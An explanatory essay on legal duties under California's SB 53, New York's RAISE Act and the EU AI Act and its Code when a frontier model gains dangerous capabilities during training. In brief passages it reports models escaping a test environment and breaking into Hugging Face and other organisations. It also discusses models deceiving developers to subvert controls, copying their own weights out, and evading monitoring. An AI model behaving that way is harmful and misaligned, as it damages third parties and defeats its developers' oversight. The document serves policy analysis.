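# Legal duties when an AI model crosses a capability threshold during development

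## How frontier models are developed and which rules govern them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Some of this testing happens during training, long before any customer can use the model. If a test partway through training finds such an ability and nobody outside the company knows, who must the company tell, and what must it do about the model?

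Most of the relevant rules are in three laws and a code. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on "frontier models", the models trained with the most computation. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but one part of it covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with that part.

Regulators sometimes learn of incidents late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

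### From pre-training to release

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of text. This can take months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model has learned a lot of chemistry, law and programming, but it follows instructions badly.

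Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of recent models' skill at long coding and reasoning tasks comes from this stage.

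During internal testing, the developer measures what the model can do, tries to provoke harmful behaviour, and checks whether the safeguards hold. During internal use, the developer's staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments, sometimes well before the public gets it. Release comes last, when the developer offers the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

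The stages of development don't follow a strict order. Developers test models during pre-training, give unfinished models to their own engineers, and resume reinforcement learning after a release to make the next version. The period "before release" can therefore include many months of quite different activities, which the rules treat differently.

Early testing depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers save them routinely so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out expensive work, and testers can load one and examine it like a finished model. Training usually continues during testing, so the results describe an earlier version of the model than the one the developer now has.

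An ability can appear between two tests partly because some tests take too long to run on every checkpoint. A multiple-choice virology exam takes a few hours, but a study of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help can take weeks.

A capability can also seem to appear suddenly when a task has many steps that must all go right. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). At 95% per step, it will succeed in 36% (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The underlying skill improved gradually, but a tester who looked only at the whole task would have seen near-total failure at one checkpoint and a serious ability at the next.

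Fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge that a pre-trained checkpoint already contained but rarely displayed. Sometimes an ability appears without further training, because someone wrote a better prompt or connected the model to better tools. The company then learns something new about an unchanged model, which matters for any legal duty whose deadline runs from discovery.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

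A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a law treats a model or its developer as covered. Its great attraction is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each fragment of text, and D the number of fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning is harder to budget for, since developers may extend it for as long as it keeps paying off.

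That example would fall just above the threshold in both state laws, which define a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's thresholds are lower. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives them as 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. The heaviest EU duties start at this second threshold, which is a tenth of the American one.

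Computation is only a proxy for danger. A developer with better data or methods can produce a worrying capability with a smaller training run, and a very large run can produce a model that lacks such capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised policymakers to be ready to change both the metric and the number. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

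A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or promise requires action. Nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will reach it, so the developer has to test the model, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers try.

Governments have set how much computation brings a company under their rules, but have largely left companies to decide how much dangerous capability is too much. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets that level. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the RAISE Act contains the same phrase. Companies also choose the level of risk they will accept under the EU's Code, although CSET stresses that they must define it beforehand and in measurable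 terms, so that they cannot loosen it when a release date approaches. Several companies had already set capability thresholds in voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Four kinds of duty

Asking what a company "must do" about a dangerous ability runs together four duties that the laws keep apart.

A duty to notify requires a developer to send information to an authority even if nothing has gone wrong. According to the European Commission's answers on enforcement, the AI Act requires providers to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year) must send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), by default every three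 months. The EU duty depends on the class of model under development and the Californian duty follows a schedule, so neither is triggered by a positive test result.

A duty to assess is a duty to test the model and estimate the risk it poses. The AI Act imposes this duty directly on providers of models with systemic risk. The state laws instead require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

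The duty to change course can mean retraining the model, adding safeguards, tightening security, delaying release or stopping altogether. The two state laws are weakest on this duty. Neither orders a developer to halt training, however dangerous the model. But both penalise a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, so if the framework promises a halt, the developer has to keep that promise. The European rules are stricter, at least as written. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and under the Code, according to CSET, they are supposed to release a model only once every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

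Finally, developers must report any "critical safety incident", and both state laws list the same four kinds. Three involve death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A worrying test result on biological weapons fits none of these categories, so a company that finds one has no incident to report, though it does have a result to assess and perhaps to include in its next summary to Cal OES.

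### Where each instrument stands on 6 December 2026

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law relies mainly on the published framework, but it also requires reports to Cal OES and provides for civil penalties, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

The RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word, so descriptions of the law written in 2025 are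 no longer reliable.

New York added some provisions of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which mostly covers ownership and contact details. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may consider adding further reporting requirements by regulation.

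Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

Congress could still override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither has become law. If either did, SB 53 would no longer apply wherever federal law preempted it, under one of its own clauses.

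The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties during the first year.

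Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

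The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's rules for certain "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). While that law was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that such a delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

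The Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the Article 55 duties are mandatory. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

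### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the Commission keeps up to date, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Providers that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter, so a small firm on the list may not have signed it.

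Meta has not signed the code of practice, and neither have the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Meta announced its refusal in July 2025. How much this mattered was debatable at the time, but in October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it describes as a match for ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the company published no benchmarks to support this. If the description is even roughly right, the model almost certainly exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and once Meta offers it in the EU, the Article 55 duties apply to Meta as they do to any signatory. Meta would then have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy those duties.

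## Whether the law applies before a model is released

When testers find a dangerous ability in a partly trained model, the company's lawyers first have to work out whether the law covers that model yet. The two state laws and the AI Act begin to apply at different points, and all three are ambiguous about unfinished models.

### An example training run

In February 2027, after the RAISE Act has taken effect, a hypothetical company starts training its first model above 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model in the US and the EU. The company had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, employs engineers in California and New York, and has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code.

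The company uses 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, but the company gets only 40% of that in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The daily total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10^24 operations.

At this rate, the run passes 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, on day 3. It passes 10^26, the threshold in both state laws, on day 29, a third of the way through training. Training ends on day 87 at 3 × 10^26.

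### California and New York: day 1 or day 29?

The two state laws use the same definitions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to pass the threshold. But it defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. By the end of day 20, the example company has used 6.9 × 10^25 operations and intends to use more. The question is whether it has a frontier model yet.

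There is a good argument that the developer has had a frontier model since the first day of training. The words "intends to use" would be pointless if a run counted only after passing 10^26 operations, because by then the developer has already used the computing power. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, because it includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. It would be odd for a law that covers risks from development not to apply to the first four weeks of a twelve-week run.

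The late reading relies on the past tense of "was trained". On this view, the company may already be a frontier developer on day 20 because of how much computation it intends to use, but it doesn't yet have a frontier model. If it abandons the run that day, no model above the threshold will ever exist. Most of the duties concern a developer's frontier models, so its safety framework would have nothing to apply to. Nothing the half-trained model did could be a critical safety incident either, since all four kinds involve a frontier model. The late reading is also easier to apply, because an outsider could in principle check how much computation a company has used, but not how much it meant to use.

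The early reading seems stronger because it leaves no word of the definition redundant. Still, California's legislature evidently expected some uncertainty. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider how well a person can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law will cover them, with the aim of "allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer.

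This question matters less for a company that has trained a frontier model before. It is already a frontier developer and, if large, must have a published framework. Only the status of the new, unfinished model is in doubt.

The revenue test can also change a company's legal status partway through a training run. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing start-up could become a large frontier developer on 1 January even if its model has not changed.

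### How fine-tuning pushes an older model over the line

Both state laws add the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those from the original training run. Suppose a company finished a model last year using 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. It now uses another 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which would take the example company's chips a little over a week. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so the old model becomes a frontier model. On the early reading, the law applies once the company decides to do the extra training.

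Several small updates can also add up to more than 10^26 operations, so a developer near that threshold has to keep a running total. Once the total passes 10^26, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the updated version. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties apply even if the extra training produced no dangerous ability.

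The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon probably falls outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the start-up has done neither. The doubt arises because the count includes the original training run as well as changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which, taken alone, might cover the start-up.

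The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a more explicit test. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the example model, that threshold would be 10^26 operations. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find or estimate its training computation, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, which the example company's chips could perform in a day.

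### New York's disclosure statement

The RAISE Act's disclosure statement is the only document a large frontier developer must file to train a frontier model in New York. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, the developer must file it even if only part of the work happens in the state, and must also have paid its share of the regulator's costs.

The statement identifies the company, the names under which it does business, its headquarters and its New York offices. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50% or more. Each company also names three contacts to answer official inquiries. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

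None of the listed items concerns what the model can do, although the new office in the Department of Financial Services may prescribe the form and require further information. The statute does not require the company to wait for approval, so it can file, pay and continue training. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so the main benefit is probably that the state knows who is building these models and whom to contact.

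After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, plus any unpaid share of costs. The daily penalty would total $87,000 over the 87-day run, while renting the cluster would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed $2 an hour per chip. The attorney general might also be able to seek the much larger penalties that apply when a company fails to submit a required document. The clause on daily penalties refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines.

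The statute doesn't define how much work in New York counts as developing a model there "in part". If the example company's chips are in Texas but a team in Manhattan writes the training code, the team's work looks like development, so filing is the cautious course. Under the early reading above, the company needs a statement on file when training starts on day 1, while under the late reading it has until day 29.

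### Notifying the European Commission

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

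The second possibility matters more because large training runs are planned in advance. According to the European Commission, companies allocate computing resources before the main pre-training run, so they should estimate the total before starting. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notice period begins. If the example company completes its estimate four weeks before day 1, its notice is due two weeks before training starts, when there is no model to test and nobody can know what it will be able to do.

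The notice can be short. It gives the estimated computation to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^26, and explains how the company reached it. The company may calculate from its hardware, as in the example above, or from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Even with that error, the example company is far above the threshold, but a company planning a run of 9 × 10^24 could easily exceed it. The Commission expects such a company to monitor its usage and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

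Companies also need to know which computation to count. The Commission includes computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as generating private synthetic data for training. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count safety evaluations, experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The state laws list the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but their rules are less detailed, so one model could have different totals under EU and California law.

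A provider can try to rebut the presumption, which is realistic for an unremarkable model because training with more than 10^25 FLOP is no longer rare. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimates that about 33 models were above the threshold in July 2025. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards don't count, because the Commission believes a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. The example company would have little chance of success, since its model is at 30 times the threshold.

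### Does the AI Act cover the training run itself?

The early notice fits poorly with Article 2(8) of the *EU AI Act* (2024), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including, according to the European Commission's summary, those from a model's development. If Article 2(8) covers the whole training run, the example company has no duty under the Act to assess its model on day 20 or day 80.

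Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The dispute gained practical importance in October 2026, when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. Euronews described the case as the rules' first enforcement test in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

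Much in the Act's text supports the reading that training is excluded. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", and the example company hasn't put its model on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, this means that an unfinished commercial model isn't a general-purpose AI model, however much computation has gone into it.

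"Research" here probably includes a company's product development as well as academic science. Recital 25 says the rules should also not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before release or use. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret its articles but can't override them. Recital 97 adds that the duties on general-purpose models should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

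Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts much of this in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The paper concludes that development before any deployment, including within the company, arguably falls outside the Act. Pistillo is less sure which activities the exclusion covers. It may cover everything from early experiments to reinforcement learning, or only some of it. In April 2025, before the duties applied, LexisNexis' legal news summary *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the Act's relevance during development among the points that were unclear to companies.

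The most important supporter of the view that the law covers training is the Commission, which enforces the rules. Its guidelines define a model's life cycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", and state that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on. The Commission relies on recital 114, under which providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Release comes late in that cycle, so a duty that began only at release would not cover the earlier stages.

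Article 52 may be even stronger evidence that the Act applies before release, because it is part of the binding text. A duty to notify when a company learns that a model *will* meet the threshold is most useful before or during training. If Article 2(8) exempted models from the whole Act until release, that wording would cover almost no cases. It could still cover a model already on sale that was about to pass 10^25 FLOP through further training, but it's hard to believe that the legislators had only that case in mind.

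The Code is written as if duties begin before release. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories agree to decide whether to proceed with "the development" of a model, and with its sale and use, based on whether its risks are acceptable. Soder and Prović read the Code as requiring assessments at predetermined milestones throughout development, which could lead to a halt. The Code is good evidence of how its drafters understood the duties, but it can't settle what the Act means, because a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to implement.

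The Commission can't settle whether the law applies before a model is released. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that reads the law differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

One possible reading reconciles the two sets of provisions by applying the duties throughout the life cycle, but only to models that eventually reach the market. A company that trains a model for sale would have to assess it during training, because it can't go back on release day and mitigate a risk that existed on day 20 of training. A company that abandons the model and never uses it would have none of these duties. The guidelines come close to this reading when they discuss providers training a model "with a view to placing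 it on the market". Pistillo also distinguishes which models the Act covers from the duties that may apply to a covered model before its public release.

This reading fits most of the text, but it might leave the Commission unable to act against a dangerous omission during training. The Commission would have to wait for a release that the company could postpone indefinitely. The notice under Article 52 would also have to be an exception, because it is due before anyone knows whether the model will reach the market.

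Whichever reading is right, the exclusion probably doesn't help a provider much with later versions of a model. The Commission treats everything that a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose the example company releases its model in June and then gives it three more months of reinforcement learning to make the next version. The company hasn't released the new version, but in the Commission's view the model is already on the market, so the extra training is not development "prior to" its placement there. The exclusion would matter mainly for the first product built on each new pre-training run.

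### Real-world testing, scientific research and internal processes

The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. Connecting a model to the internet during testing doesn't necessarily meet that definition.

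The example company could argue that its unfinished model isn't a system, which is true of a bare file of weights. The argument weakens once testers give the model tools and let it act as an agent, because the result looks very much like an AI system. It's harder to say what follows if the testers intend to run a simulation but accidentally leave the model connected to the internet. A regulator could emphasise that the conditions were real, while a defence lawyer could emphasise that nobody set out to test the system for its intended purpose in those conditions, and the definition doesn't settle which argument is right.

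Article 2(6) separately excludes models that a developer has "specifically" built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A small model trained only to study how deception arises in neural networks might qualify. The example company plans to sell its model, so it can't rely on this exclusion, no matter how much scientific research it does with the model first.

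The last exemption, in recital 97, covers a company's own model used for purely internal processes. It applies only if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that only sorts the company's old meeting notes might meet both conditions if the notes contain nothing sensitive. A model that screens job applicants in Paris would fail the second. The Commission goes further and treats internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market, if the people affected are in the EU or the model otherwise falls within the Act's scope.

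That would bring some models within the Act before any customer has access to them. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this would include many systems that a developer's staff use internally, since a model is of little use until someone connects it to tools and data. If so, the research exclusion may end well before the public launch, perhaps on the day the company's engineers in Europe start working with the model.

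### The company's duties on three dates

The example company had no earlier frontier model, so all of its duties depend on this training run. For simplicity, we assume its staff don't yet use the model in their work.

| | Before day 1 | Day 20 (6.9 × 10^25) | Day 50 (1.7 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | Framework and incident reporting, on the early reading only | Framework and incident reporting |
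| RAISE Act | Have the disclosure statement ready for day 1, on the early reading | As for SB 53, plus the statement | Framework, incident reporting and the statement |
| AI Act, Article 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of the estimate | Notice already overdue if not sent | Notice already overdue if not sent |
| AI Act, Article 55 | None | Assess and mitigate risk, on the Commission's reading | Assess and mitigate risk, on the Commission's reading |

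Before training starts on day 1, the company's only clear duty is to notify the European Commission. Under California law, it hasn't yet "initiated the training" of any model, so planning a large run doesn't make it a frontier developer, even if it has already bought the chips.

By day 20 the company can no longer excuse a missing EU notice by saying it didn't foresee passing the threshold. The model passed 10^25 on day 3, so even a company that had made no estimate would have had to notify by day 17. US law is much less certain. If a test on day 20 shows that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the company has to follow its framework under the early reading, but has no framework duty for this model under the late one. A cautious company would publish the framework before starting, since it will need one by day 29 anyway.

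On day 50 that disagreement has almost disappeared, because the company has already used more than 10^26 operations on the model and the definition doesn't require a completed run. A lawyer could still argue that a model "was trained" only once training has finished, which would postpone all the duties to day 87. The company must now follow its framework and report a critical safety incident if one occurs. It doesn't yet owe the public a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. Sending a checkpoint to an outside laboratory for testing wouldn't count as deployment, because both state laws define "deploy" to exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation.

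## Testing during training and deciding whether to continue

A company that accepts it has duties on day 50 still has to work out when to test the model, which results should worry it, and whether such a result means training must stop. The EU's Code of Practice covers all of this in some detail, although the company sets most of the numbers. California and New York leave nearly everything to a document the company writes.

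### The Code's framework and its odd deadline

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists ten commitments on safety and security. A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses systemic risks and keeps them acceptable. In the framework, the company must explain when it will test a model during the model's life and why it chose those times. It must also explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to continue developing a model.

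The company must approve the framework "no later than four weeks after having notified the Commission" about the model, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. For the example company, the four-week limit comes first. Its notice was due two weeks before training began. If it gave notice then, its framework is due on day 15 of training, after about 5 × 10^25 operations. If it notified the Commission as soon as it had an estimate, four weeks before training began, the framework is due on day 1. Notifying the Commission earlier therefore gives the company an earlier deadline, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

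### Setting the levels of danger in advance

The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". A signatory must define tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

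The company sets its own limits, but it has to justify them and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities the testers failed to bring out, improvements to the model after the test, and people getting around the safeguards. If a company decides that a score of 50% on a laboratory-planning test is too dangerous, and its testers have tended to understate such scores by 10 points, it should act at 40%. The Code doesn't prescribe numbers for the limits or the margin, so two careful companies could set quite different limits for the same ability.

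Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. These forecasts give the AI Office some idea of what is coming before there are test results to report. However, a company can easily make its forecast useless by giving a range so wide, such as "one to six years", that it is almost impossible to get wrong.

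### Trigger points and the full assessment

For the period between the start of training and release, the Code relies mainly on trigger points, which are moments chosen in advance when the company runs "lighter-touch model evaluations". A company can tie them to the calendar, the amount of training computation, a stage such as the start of reinforcement learning, or changes in how people use the model, such as new tools or more users. The tests can be automatic, and they don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations.

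A full assessment is much more work. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes state-of-the-art testing, some of it open-ended so that testers can find abilities they weren't looking for, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company must complete this process at least once before the model reaches the market.

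A disturbing result at a trigger point can bring the full assessment forward, or at least require broader or deeper testing. Where the company puts its trigger points therefore matters a lot. The Code sets no minimum frequency for them and requires only that they be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose.

Suppose the example company tests its model at 10^25 operations and again at each fourfold rise in computation. Some developers' voluntary frameworks have used this kind of rule. To the nearest day, the tests fall on days 3, 12 and 46. The next test would come at 6.4 × 10^26 operations, which would take these chips 185 days to reach, but training ends on day 87.

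On day 50 the model becomes able to give expert help with a biological weapon. Nobody finds out until the company tests the finished model on day 87. In those 37 days the company uses another 1.3 × 10^26 operations in training, more than 40% of the run's total, and spends about $178 million on computing at the price assumed earlier.

Testing after each fourfold increase in computation leaves longer and longer gaps between tests. At a constant rate of computation, a test on day *t* is followed by one on day 4*t*, so the wait is always three times as long as the training so far. This spacing makes some sense if abilities improve by similar amounts with each fourfold increase, as scores on many benchmarks roughly do, but it works badly for an ability that appears suddenly.

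Adding a test every 14 days largely solves the problem. The extra tests fall on days 14, 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84, so the company discovers the new ability on day 56, six days after it appears. The longest wait occurs when the ability appears just after a test, and it is 14 days plus the time the next test takes to run.

This assumes that the test works. If a quick test has a 30% chance of missing the ability, the company could miss it on day 56 and still have two more fortnightly tests before the run ends. If the three tests were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.3^3, or about 3%. The true figure is probably higher, because a test that failed on day 56 for lack of a good prompt will tend to fail in the same way on day 70. Changing the prompts and tools between tests would help more than running the same test more often.

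### Does an unacceptable risk stop training?

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories will "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its sale or use, if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the signatory must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

Read literally, this covers training, because it lists development separately from sale and use. A recital to the chapter also refers to development both before and after a model reaches the market. The company's eventual report to the AI Office must describe how it decided to proceed with development, which suggests that the company has such a decision to make.

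But the specific steps that follow are weaker than the rule. The company must withhold or restrict the model's release as necessary, add safety or security measures, and assess the risks again, but the steps do not include pausing the training run. A ban on all further development would also block some safety measures, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a form of training. The most workable reading is that the company must suspend training that would increase the risk but may carry out training that reduces it.

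How long a suspension would last depends on what makes the risk unacceptable. A model that can help make a biological weapon is very dangerous in the hands of the public, but while it is on a secure server with a few vetted users, most of the danger comes from thieves and rogue employees. If the company encrypted the checkpoints and gave fewer people access, it could conclude that the risk of further development was acceptable and resume training within days, long before it could justify a release. The Code appears to allow this, since it treats development, sale and use as decisions a company might make separately.

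That argument is much less convincing for loss of control. Keeping the public from using a model does little to stop it from evading its developer's monitoring, and further training could make it better at doing so.

The Code contains a duty to stop, but the company decides when it applies, using criteria that it wrote. The AI Office can challenge those criteria as inadequate. The duty's legal force also depends on whether the AI Act covers training, which is disputed. If it doesn't, a signatory that keeps training when it should stop has broken a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would struggle to treat this as a breach of Article 55.

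### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Code therefore requires developers to secure a model's weights throughout its life, until they publish or securely delete them.

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It must also cover insiders, including disgruntled staff and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems.

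A company may raise its security in stages as a model becomes more capable. On day 56, the example company therefore urgently needs to secure or delete every checkpoint it has saved since day 50. Any of them may contain the dangerous ability, and all of them have had the protection the company thought suitable for a weaker model. If the ability had gone unnoticed until day 87, there would have been 37 days of such checkpoints.

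The Code exempts a model from this security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Under the glossary, this comparison applies to each version separately. A checkpoint from day 3 would very likely qualify for the exemption, so the commitment might not bind the company in the first days of training and then begin to apply at a point the company can identify only by testing.

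### What the AI Office learns before release

Under the Code, a company doesn't have to contact the AI Office merely because a model has crossed a tier. Before release, the Office mostly receives information about the company's plans. It gets the Article 52 notice with the estimate of computation, and then access to the complete framework within five business days of the company approving it. The same terms apply to any update.

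The Office could learn of a surprising result indirectly. If a model's capabilities change materially in a way that casts doubt on the framework, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate. Suppose the example company had forecast that it would reach its next biological tier in 2029, but the model reaches it in the spring of 2027. The company would have to revise the forecast, explain the change in a changelog, and give the Office the new version within five business days of approving it. An attentive official would probably infer the result from the revision. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the review that comes before approval.

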